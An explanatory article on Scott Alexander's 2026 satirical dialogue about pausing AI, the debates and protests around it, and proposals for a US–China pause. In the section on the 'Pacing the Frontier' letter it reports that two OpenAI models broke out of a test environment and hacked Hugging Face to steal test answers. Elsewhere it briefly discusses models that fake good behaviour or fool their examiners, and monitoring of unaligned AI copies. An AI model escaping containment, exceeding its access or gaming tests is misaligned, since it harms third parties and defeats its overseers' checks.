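# Scott Alexander's essay "Every Debate On Pausing AI"

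## Scott Alexander and proposals to pause AI

*Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a short satirical dialogue that the American blogger Scott Alexander published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in the last week of March 2026. A Supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate an agreement to pause the development of more powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and an Opponent keeps replying as if the United States would pause alone. The dispute it makes fun of goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest systems for six months. About 30,000 people signed it. Alexander wrote about the arguments that followed, and that autumn he tried to sort out what the different participants wanted.

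### Alexander and his blog

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and wrote there about psychiatry, science, philosophy and politics, often in very long posts that reviewed the research on a single question. In June 2020 he took the posts down because, he said, a New York Times reporter planned to print his full name. He launched a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack in January 2021.

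The blog is a meeting place for the rationalist community, a loose network of people who care about reasoning well. Many of them worried about AI long before the subject was popular. Readers hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has praised the blog as essential reading in the tech industry. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, the interviewer calls both of Alexander's blogs "highly influential". The size of the readership is harder to establish. In Astral Codex Ten's *Subscrive Drive '25 + Free Unlocked Posts* (2025), Alexander gave no totals but said that paid subscriptions grew in the first year, shrank every year from 2022, and had lately begun to level out. Most posts are free, so paying readers are presumably a small part of the audience.

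In 2025 Alexander also published AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast scenario, with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he called himself a part-time volunteer who did some writing and publicity, and he took no credit for the forecast itself. In the scenario, AI agents that write code become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and by early 2028 this produces superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alexander's own median guess was slower, somewhere between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. In the scenario, China also steals the leading American model and stays almost level, and both countries then cut corners on safety because each is afraid of the other. A pause agreed between the two governments is an attempt to prevent them from doing so.

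### What a pause would stop

Developers build a modern AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Frontier training means training a model more capable than any that exists. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A pause, in the usual sense, stops frontier training but not inference. People could keep using existing chatbots and coding agents, and companies could keep selling them, but developers would not train the next, stronger generation.

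A pause on frontier training runs would still need a way to tell them from ordinary ones. In 2023 the common proposal was a threshold in compute, the computing power used for training. Governments would forbid any run that used more compute than, for example, GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. Smaller runs would be unrestricted or regulated, depending on the proposal. Some people preferred a threshold that rose every year, because chips get cheaper and a fixed one becomes easier to evade.

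Alexander has used "pause" in more than one sense. The Supporter in his dialogue wants both countries to slow down the training of new AIs. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, posted earlier the same month, Alexander explained a "mutual pause" as companies agreeing to stop AI research. Research includes far more than training runs. Much of it consists of small experiments with better methods, which a compute threshold set at the frontier would not restrict.

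Pauses also differ in who stops and on what terms, and the dialogue's joke depends on this difference. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops developing more capable AI whatever its rivals do. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used to have roughly this kind of commitment, promising to pause if its own AI became too dangerous. The protest group Stop The AI Race (2026) complained that Anthropic had "quietly dropped" the commitment in February 2026. The commitment counts as unilateral because, in the group's description, it did not depend on what competitors did.

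In a joint pause (also called a bilateral or mutual pause), the United States and China, perhaps with other states, agree to stop together. No such agreement exists, but the activist group PauseAI asks for an international treaty that China would also have to sign.

A conditional pause is either a promise to stop if the other main developers stop too, or a stop that ends if they do not follow. According to Stop The AI Race, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one. A chief executive who makes such a promise gives up nothing until competitors match it, so it is much easier to ask for than a unilateral pause. But a promise from one company does not slow development on its own.

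People want to pause AI largely because alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, remains unsolved. The worry is greatest for systems smarter than the people who check them. A model might behave well because humans still have power over it, even though its goals are quite different, and its good behaviour in tests would then be little evidence of alignment. In 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. A pause might give researchers time to reduce that risk.

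Competition makes the time hard to find. A company or government may well prefer that everybody go slower but refuse to slow down alone, because its rivals would take the lead. Alexander described such traps years earlier in "Meditations on Moloch", and he counted the risks from AI among them. If he is right, appealing to one developer's conscience will not do much, but an agreement that binds all the rivals at once might help. Many people who accept the danger still think a pause would make it worse.

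### The 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum

Several of them joined a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism announced it on 8 September and recruited campaigners, forecasters, AI researchers and critics of a pause. Alexander had agreed beforehand to write the conclusion. His summary appeared on the forum on 10 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate*.

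In that summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Alexander sorted the opinions into five groups. He called the open letter's six-month halt Simple Pause, and reported that the organisers could not find anyone to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the halt might change nothing. If it did have an effect, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and every company would rush to use them when it ended. Progress would then come in one sudden jump instead of gradually, a problem that people in the field call compute overhang. And if America paused while China did not, China would catch up for no gain. The complaint that the Opponent repeats in 2026 was therefore already in the 2023 summary, as a fair objection to one particular proposal.

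The Surgical Pause was an attempt to fix this. Its proponents would pause AI development just before dangerous AI arrived, when alignment researchers would have the most advanced models to study, and for as long as the lead over rivals allowed. If China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years. The leading company could in theory do this without a treaty or even a conversation with its competitors. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised something similar, "with varying levels of believability". But perhaps nobody will know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is.

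David Manheim, one of the most active participants, wanted a Regulatory Pause, in which governments would hold back new frontier models until they had built an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would approve small systems with little scrutiny and test large ones, for instance by asking a model to hack computers or spread copies of itself. Thomas Larsen, who later joined the AI 2027 team, proposed his own version. Alexander expected such an agency to be far too cautious. He compared it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he said had prevented major accidents by stopping new plants from being built. He overstated this, since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came in 1979, four years after the commission began work, and dozens of reactors started up under its supervision. He thought someone who feared extinction might accept such a strict regulator,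 but someone who feared only more spam should find it depressing.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought even this was not enough. The case for a Total Stop is that no approval process helps if a sufficiently capable AI could fool its examiners or do terrible damage from inside the test laboratory. But a stop has to hold even if some countries refuse to join, and even as training methods improve and ordinary computers get faster, so that eventually someone could train a dangerous system on a laptop. Alexander could imagine a stop delaying such a system by a few decades at most.

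Nora Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, argued for No Pause. She thought alignment research was going fairly well and needed advanced models to experiment on. She also listed ten harms she expected from a pause. For example, illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, the least careful researchers would join companies in countries that had not paused, and those countries' governments would spend heavily to leap ahead. Five of the ten harms depend on some countries staying outside the agreement. The other five, such as companies finding loopholes in any definition of a frontier model, would also arise under a joint pause.

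Alexander thought there had been little real debate. Most people posted a manifesto and did not engage further, and the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. Manheim said afterwards that the terms had misled people and that many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters were not proposing. Alexander turned a similar complaint into a comedy, "Every Debate On Pausing AI", two and a half years later. His own classification of the positions drew the same kind of objection from Holly Elmore, who was organising protests for a pause. She wrote to him that he had relied too much on the opponents in distinguishing a mere pause from a regulatory one, and that campaigners like her mostly wanted one long pause that lasted until alignment or regulation worked. Alexander also wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous,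 but Manheim had been surprised to meet people who expected AI systems to be safe by default.

Alexander gave the idea of a pause lukewarm support at the time. He was willing to consider a regulatory or a surgical pause, "a strong one if proponents can secure multilateral cooperation", and otherwise a unilateral one small enough to keep America ahead of hostile countries. He did not want AI to stop for good, because he put the chance of civilisation ending or badly decaying within a century without it at more than 50%. To the objection that China would never agree, he replied that a government can open negotiations and then sign only if enough others do. The Supporter in "Every Debate On Pausing AI" is still trying to make this argument in 2026.

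### March 2026

By 26 November 2025, Alexander had written that most people who discuss pausing AI "want a mutual pause", in a post that an independent index of the blog quotes under the entry *Pause AI*. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march in London on 28 February 2026, which its British branch helped to organise. They marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to ask the chief executives to support a pause.

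The next protest was in San Francisco. In Open Thread 424, Alexander told his readers that protesters would ask the companies for a conditional commitment. He called this a reasonable request, but thought the companies so unlikely to agree that the protest would mostly raise awareness. On Saturday 21 March, just after the White House released its framework for national AI legislation, the protesters marched from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Campbell (2026) reported for local television, in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that their organiser, Michael Trazzi, said they feared systems that could automate AI research and improve themselves.

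Campbell counted "dozens" of protesters, while the organisers' event page lists 189 people as having gone. The AI researcher David Krueger, who gave a speech, published a newsletter account titled *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Either figure could fit that title, because earlier American protests specifically about AI safety had been tiny. Krueger acknowledged that there had probably been larger protests about AI for other reasons, such as data centres. He also noticed that nearly everyone who came seemed to know someone else who was coming, so the movement had apparently not yet reached the general public.

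Alexander published the dialogue four days after the march, in the same week that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were promoting a bill to halt the construction of data centres. The index of the blog dates the dialogue to Wednesday 25 March. This is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026), which lists it between open threads 426 and 427. The threads are weekly, and counting by week places these two on Monday 23 and Monday 30 March. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427*, Alexander called the dialogue "last week's post" and began to answer the readers who had complained about it.

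## What the essay says and how readers took it

The dialogue on Astral Codex Ten is a little over a thousand words long, with no narrator and two speakers called only Supporter and Opponent. The Supporter begins by proposing talks with China about an agreement that both countries could inspect and enforce. The Opponent interrupts to say that America cannot pause unilaterally, because China would destroy it. The Supporter explains again that both sides would stop, and the Opponent warns that China would use its lead to erode Americans' rights and freedoms. On the third attempt, the Supporter agrees that a unilateral pause would not work, and still gets the same reply. When the Supporter complains about not being listened to, the Opponent answers that China won't listen when Americans ask it nicely not to destroy them.

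### Four guesses at the real objection

The Supporter then guesses that the Opponent's real objection is that China would never agree to a pause. The Supporter admits that it might not, but gives several reasons to ask. Low-level discussions with Chinese scientists have gone fairly well. China is losing the race, so it has a stronger incentive to pause than America does. Xi Jinping has expressed mild concern about the risks of AI, which is more than the American government has done. And if China refuses now, negotiators could still draft a preliminary framework to use after a "warning shot", an incident frightening enough to change minds in both governments. The Opponent says no, the problem is that the Supporter wants to pause unilaterally while China rushes forward, and adds that this is close to treason.

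The Opponent may instead be worried that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. The Supporter agrees that each country would have to be able to check on the other, and mentions ideas for how they could lightly monitor each other's data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI. The Supporter says that "the math mostly works out" and that this would be less intrusive than the nuclear monitoring countries have already accepted. The Opponent replies that the plan is flawed because America's enemies won't pause. This is the closest the Opponent comes to a relevant answer, since somebody who expected China to cheat might say the same thing. But the Opponent is still describing a plan in which only America stops, and offers no opinion on the monitoring.

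The Supporter next guesses that the Opponent does not want to lose the benefits of AI. The proposal is milder than the word "pause" suggests. The two countries would first build the means to carry out a pause, then agree on a red line that would trigger it and green lines describing the methods of control they needed to see before winding it down. Both governments and the scientific community would have a say. The timing is a little like that of the Surgical Pause in the 2023 debate, except that two rivals would choose the moment together. The Supporter concedes that such a plan could slide into a general hostility to technology and says there are ways to make this less likely, but does not name any. The Opponent answers with the Supporter's own complaint, "you're not listening to me at all", and goes back to China racing ahead to the prize.

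Finally, the Opponent might fear the economic damage from getting rid of the chatbots people already use. The Supporter corrects this misunderstanding by explaining that a pause would slow down training in both countries and leave inference alone. The Opponent replies that while America pauses training, China would train faster than ever. The Opponent has apparently understood that the pause would affect training, but not that it would apply to China too.

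### Three quotations and a challenge

The Supporter, by now exasperated, says there are plenty of reasons to worry about a pause, starting with the possibility that China might refuse or secretly defect, and that it would be exciting to debate them. But they can't have that debate while the Opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral pause, which the Supporter says "almost nobody" wants. The Supporter quotes three sources as evidence.

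The first is PauseAI, which the Supporter describes as the biggest activist group in the area. It is "primarily asking for an international pause", enforced by a treaty that China would also have to sign. The second quotation comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. He wants enough major powers to say first that they are willing to stop, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by agreeing. He is not asking for a reader's own country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind".

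David Krueger, who had spoken at the San Francisco march a few days earlier, gives the third. He sets out a sequence in which the heads of the AI companies agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then the rest of the world. He points out that America does not pause alone at any step. He says he still concentrates on America because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating. That focus helps explain the confusion, since a passer-by who saw the marchers outside three American companies could easily conclude that they wanted only Americans to stop.

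Alexander chose the three examples for their prominence, and they are good evidence of what the best-known campaigners publicly ask for. They are weaker evidence for his claim that "almost nobody" supports a unilateral pause. PauseAI used the word "primarily", which leaves room for other requests, and the Yudkowsky passage describes a goal but doesn't rule out that he would prefer a unilateral pause to none. A few commenters doubted the claim for these reasons.

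After the quotations, the Supporter says that anyone who thinks somebody is demanding a unilateral pause has "a responsibility to say who it is". If the Opponent can find such a person, the Supporter promises to criticise them just as hard. Alexander had a chance to keep this promise in the autumn of 2026, but in the dialogue the Opponent doesn't name anybody. Instead, the Opponent complains that the Supporter has ignored the key point and predicts that Americans will have to learn Chinese. When the Supporter gives up and declares the debate over, the Opponent crows that this is another unilateral pause, and that one side can stop talking while the other keeps going. Then somebody cuts the Opponent's microphone. The ending is funnier than the rest because the Opponent is right, for once, about what happens when only one side stops, though neither of them ever disputed it.

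### What Alexander claims and what he leaves out

Alexander argues in the dialogue that opponents of a pause respond as if its supporters wanted a unilateral pause, when they are asking for a joint one. He says a fair debate would address other questions, such as whether China would agree, whether it would cheat, and what the world would lose by waiting.

The quotations directly support the first of these claims. The dialogue's only evidence for the claim about opponents is the Opponent, a character Alexander made up. Alexander does not name or quote any real opponent who argues this way, even though his Supporter tells people who complain about calls for a unilateral pause that they should say whom they mean. He gave some examples in the comments, but only after a reader asked for them.

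His picture of a fair debate is also incomplete, because the Supporter never considers that the Opponent might simply think AI is safe enough. The dialogue assumes the danger and, apart from mentioning Xi's concern about alignment, hardly discusses why anybody would want a pause. Yet a commenter who campaigns for a pause wrote that they had argued about it dozens of times, and that every objection they heard depended on an unspoken belief that AI would not kill us. If this is typical, settling how to monitor data centres would not bring the two sides much closer, because one of them would see no reason for the monitoring.

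Alexander also does not argue that a joint pause would work. The Supporter only sketches answers, without giving figures for the monitoring, identifying the Chinese scientists, or saying what the talks with them achieved. A commenter who agreed with the Supporter asked to see the ideas and the math, and wondered whether any of the discussions were public. Another thought a few footnotes would have helped considerably. These complaints are fair if the dialogue is read as a case for a pause, and that case is thin. But Alexander's point about the quality of the debate requires only that the objections to a joint pause be worth discussing, and the Supporter says they are.

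Many readers took the dialogue as a case for a pause anyway. One told Alexander that no government could stop the progress of AI and dismissed his ideas to the contrary as fantasies. Another apparently accused pause supporters of trusting China, judging by Alexander's explanation for banning the commenter. He wrote that the dialogue made it "pretty obvious" that nobody was trusting China, and he called the comment aggressively ignorant of the monitoring systems people had proposed. A reader who watched these exchanges thought the comment section was demonstrating Alexander's point.

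### The straw man dispute

The most frequent complaint in the comments was that the Opponent is a straw man, an invented and easily refuted version of an opposing view. Several readers called the dialogue the worst thing Alexander had published, or close to it. They were holding him to his own standard, since he had made his name partly by stating views he disagreed with more generously than their defenders did. His 2014 essay "Weak Men Are Superweapons" describes the damage people do by attacking a weak man, a real but unrepresentative bad version of a view. One disappointed reader, an ally who had attended the recent protest, had been in arguments roughly like the dialogue. But this reader said that Alexander's old blog had offered a way out of political polarisation in 2016, and feared that the new post would only add to it.

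Other commenters replied that a straw man is by definition a position nobody holds, and that people in the same thread were endorsing this one. One of them kept a running count, with links, that reached three. Another reader noticed that only one of the three simply sided with the Opponent. The other two argued that China would not keep to an agreement.

One commenter argued that if China is certain to break any agreement, every pause agreed with China is unilateral in practice. On this view, the Opponent understands the Supporter's proposal, but calls it "unilateral" and skips a step that seems too obvious to state. A commenter compared the Supporter to someone who wants to stop global warming by having everybody jump at the same time to shift the Earth's orbit. Critics would say the plan won't work and talk about something else, and its inventor would accuse them of failing to engage.

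Some real opponents probably think this way, and their reasoning deserves an answer. But it does not justify the Opponent's replies in the dialogue. The Supporter asks directly whether the problem is that China would not stick to an agreement, and an opponent with this reason in mind could just say yes. The skipped step is also the point in dispute, and an opponent who leaves it unstated never has to give evidence that China would certainly cheat or could do so without being caught.

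In his replies, Alexander defended the essay mostly by arguing that the pattern in its dialogue was common. He estimated that a "shockingly large" share of the articles he had read against a pause, perhaps 80%, followed it. He wanted to make the pattern so conspicuous that the next reader who met it would recognise it as unacceptable. When a reader objected to the word "every", he said that he had meant it informally, as in "Every Bay Area House Party", his series of comic sketches about Californian technologists, and that the joke was fair for something that was 80% true. When somebody asked for examples, he gave half a dozen links, but the person who went through them did not think they justified the figure.

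The objection to "every" in the title is the weakest of the complaints, because few people expect a comic title to be exact. Taken literally, the title is false, since the 2023 debate that Alexander summarised on Astral Codex Ten is a counterexample.

The number matters more for the charge that the Opponent is a straw man. If four in five articles respond to a proposal for a joint pause as if it were unilateral, then the Opponent is an exaggerated portrait of the typical critic, and not even a weak man, because a weak man has to be unrepresentative. If the true share is small, the readers who called the Opponent a weak man were right. Settling the dispute requires a count, and Alexander offered only a rough impression. Three commenters are not enough to settle it, and neither are the many thoughtful opponents other readers said they had met.

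One of Alexander's defenders pointed out that hardly any of this debate takes place face to face. It consists mostly of separate articles, whose writers often assume that a joint pause is impossible or do not mention it. That is a real failing, but these writers have nobody there to correct them, whereas the Opponent is corrected repeatedly and ignores it every time. The Opponent's fault is worse, closer to bad faith than to carelessness, and the articles cannot show that it is common. Alexander said that some of his material came from discussions in person, and one commenter thought the dialogue was almost word for word what happened with Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, and David Sacks, the Trump adviser. Another commenter asked whether a recording or transcript existed.

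Another defence of the essay was that readers had focused on the Opponent and overlooked the Supporter, whose speeches raise the serious objections to a joint pause and reply to them. One commenter called this a steelman (the strongest version of a view one disagrees with) inside a straw man. Alexander similarly said that the dialogue would have been a straw man if he had claimed that no other argument was possible, but he had tried to let readers see the other arguments and see that the debate never got to them. When a reader set out a careful case against pausing, based on the promising behaviour of current models and on the people who would die while a cure for ageing was delayed, Alexander agreed that this was "the actual good position" but repeated that the public debate was mostly about something else.

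This defence is half right. The Supporter raises the objections and treats most of them with respect, but also answers them, and nobody challenges the answers. One commenter pointed out that if China has a stronger incentive to pause because it is losing, as the Supporter says, then America has a good reason to keep going. The same commenter thought the red and green lines would do little to reassure somebody who wanted the benefits of AI soon, and compared them to stopping a car to fit more seat belts when the point of having it is to get places fast. The Opponent could have made either argument, but Alexander gave the Opponent only one thing to say, which makes the Supporter's answers look stronger than they are.

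The last complaint, about the form itself, has the most force. Readers who liked the Supporter's arguments said they could not use them, because sending the dialogue to someone who opposed a pause would amount to calling them the Opponent or, as one reader put it, a Simplicio, the slow-witted defender of the old astronomy in Galileo's dialogue. Another worried that the reasonable 20% would no longer want to talk to a writer who had publicly reduced "every debate" to the other 80%. At least one reader said the essay had made them more suspicious of people who support a pause. The form is also easy to use against the Supporter. A sceptical commenter wrote a version in which a calm critic asks how chatbots will lead to the end of the world, and the Supporter answers by telling everyone to burn their iPhones.

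One reader observed that in the "Every Bay Area House Party" sketches, Alexander makes fun of people he likes as well as people he doesn't. The jokes in this dialogue are nearly all at the expense of one side, so comparing it with those sketches did not help much. Several readers had kept waiting for a second half in which he took up the better arguments. One suggested dropping the Opponent, turning each of the Supporter's guesses into a question, and printing the answers underneath. That list would have kept nearly all the useful content and insulted nobody, but it would not have shown what the conversation is like, which was what Alexander was angry about.

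One commenter thought the insult had been productive because it provoked people who disliked being misrepresented to explain their actual reasons in the comments, which a careful essay might not have done. Many did explain them, arguing about whether China could hide a data centre underground, whether both armies would carry on in secret, and whether anyone should trust an American government to keep its side of the agreement.

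## The case for a pause agreed with China

The Supporter in Alexander's dialogue asks for a joint pause without explaining why both countries have to stop. People who design such agreements start from the claim that a superintelligence nobody can control would be dangerous whoever built it. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that if anyone develops it anywhere on Earth, "it's a threat to people everywhere". If he is right, a pause by the United States alone would leave the danger in place and make the builder more likely to be Chinese.

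Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore agree with the Opponent's repeated claim that a unilateral pause would let China catch up. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up, so they want the two governments to begin and then bring in nearly everyone else.

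Rivalry also gives every developer a reason to continue. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Stop The AI Race quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that he can't slow down while geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology almost as fast. Both men may be right about their own positions, but a joint pause would remove most of their reason to hurry.

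People can support a joint pause without being sure of disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is a far greater risk than governments accept from nuclear power or anything else they regulate. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also point out that a halt would help with mass unemployment and criminal misuse of AI, so people who aren't worried about misaligned machines might still want one.

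The argument depends heavily on the premise that the first company to build a superintelligence would probably lose control of it. If that company could reliably control it, then it would matter a great deal which company and which country got there first, and a government confident of winning would have a reason to race.

### Promises from the companies

The Supporter quotes David Krueger's sequence, which begins with a conditional pause among the companies and then moves to governments. His one-sentence outline doesn't explain how one step would lead to the next. Presumably, governments would find a pause easier to negotiate if their own companies had already said they would accept it.

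Stop The AI Race campaigns for the first step. It wants the chief executive of every major AI company to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other major developer in the world credibly does so, with independent auditors checking. The group calls this a "pause in principle". It put the request to Demis Hassabis in September 2025. By its own account, he replied favourably the following January but warned that international coordination was one of the main bottlenecks. The group also reports that Amodei told an audience at Davos he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Both men were apparently waiting for somebody else to arrange the coordination, and the campaigners argue that a public promise would help.

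The novelist Robin Sloan joined a second march in San Francisco in July 2026 because he admired the simplicity of its demand. Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, also quotes a statement from the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, that comes close to accepting that demand. The institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. However, the institute did not promise this, and its statement applied only if someone first built systems to verify that developers had slowed down or paused, which the institute said it would help to do.

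Later that month, employees across the industry asked the American government for help with those systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", the day after it came out on 28 July. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace" progress at the frontier, and asked Washington to support an international effort to develop them. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anybody could understand or control. A few days before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

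The signatories did not ask any company in the letter to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to pause later. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside rival companies think a coordinated slowdown might become necessary, but it isn't an endorsement of any particular agreement.

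If even one lab refused, none of these promises would take effect. "Every other lab" includes the Chinese ones, so even Krueger's first step would need cooperation from companies whose government has not yet agreed to anything. Neither Krueger's outline nor the protesters' demand specifies how long the pause would last or what would end it.

### Red lines and green lines

Under the Supporter's own plan, a red line would start the pause and green lines would end it. The two countries would prepare for the pause in advance, much as the employees' letter later requested. Alexander gives no example of a red line, but one might be an AI system that could do most of the work of designing its successor. In that case, training would continue until somebody built such a system.

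A conditional pause is attractive diplomatically because a government that doubts AI is dangerous can still sign. It only has to agree on what would count as danger. Negotiators could also settle the details before an emergency, when they would have more time to think.

Scher and colleagues think waiting is a mistake. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so developers might discover that a model had crossed the red line only after training it, when a pause on training would be too late. If the finished model could do catastrophic harm just by running, the agreement would also have to control inference, which would require much more intrusive supervision. Meanwhile, there would be more chips to track, and governments might start building secret data centres. A more cautious red line would reduce these problems, but it would stop training sooner, and it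 would be harder to persuade a government that isn't worried yet to accept it.

### A treaty to stop now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, calls a complete halt Plan S. The S stands for "Shut It All Down", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a plan of this kind, but it does not use the name, which became public eight months later.

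Scher and colleagues would limit training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Countries that joined would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many. They set the limit below what companies had already used because better training methods let the same amount of computing produce a more capable model each year. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

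A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the main limit, and anyone could download many of them. Governments couldn't realistically prevent people from using those models, but they might prevent large upgrades.

The draft also requires that any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ would take them about two years. But an upgrade of 10²³ FLOP would take only about ten weeks, so the chip rule protects the limit on upgrades much less well.

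Limits on computing would not work for long if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP would match what takes 10²⁴ today, and eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough to train a dangerous AI. They would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical technology. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they take no pleasure in proposing it.

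An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under it would draw up the detailed rules. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council would act only by consensus, so either government could block a finding that it had broken the rules.

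Enforcement against the two largest powers would therefore depend mostly on what they could do to each other. Any member with credible evidence that someone inside or outside the agreement was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would also have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The council would review the action, and the other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

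The treaty would have no expiry date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of chips. The remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success behind them and agreed on methods that worked, and once there were strong controls on misuse. They think this could take decades, and that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

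They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign such a treaty yet. They outline a gradual route to it, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and then private disclosures about powerful systems. They also concede that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and delay benefits that more capable models could bring.

### Plan A

Alexander prefers a plan that keeps more of those benefits. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called AI 2040, and described it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander wrote some of it, though he contributed less than he had to AI 2027, and explained the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote that the American government makes only good decisions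 in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, including by trying to cheat.

The agreement comes in the late 2020s, after a series of alarming incidents. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies resume training stronger models, up to a shared ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies can still sell their models, and people everywhere can use them.

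Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, explained the rest of the design in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies would have to publish almost everything about how they trained their models. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices, and other companies and countries could catch up, so nobody would gain an overwhelming lead. But the number of chips would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The plan would therefore put America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the rival power could easily destroy them.

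Under the plan, both countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s. By then the best models are about as capable as the top human experts, but faster and cheaper, and companies can run millions or billions of copies. The copies spend the following years working on alignment. Alexander thinks people could use them safely even if they were not fully aligned, because they would be in sealed data centres with other AIs and humans watching them. He does not think this would work on a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops at this level. In his post, Alexander allows about ten years for this stage, but a stop in the mid-2030s leaves only about five before 2040. However, according to 80,000 Hours, the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

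Life under Plan A would still feel fast. The economy would roughly double every year, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans would still have paid work, while everybody would receive a share of the wealth from AI. Alexander uses this to appeal to people who want faster progress. He offers them a cure for cancer in 2035, which is sooner than many of them expect one.

Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at between 5% and 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. That is higher than the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable, but he thinks every alternative is worse.

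| Proposal | What it bans | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional promises (Krueger and Stop The AI Race) | New frontier models, once every major developer agrees to stop | No term given | Not specified |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research leading towards superintelligence | No expiry date, possibly decades | A long record of success in alignment, with controls on misuse |
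| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Models above a shared ceiling, which stops rising in the mid-2030s | Until about 2040, or longer if necessary | Very high confidence in alignment |

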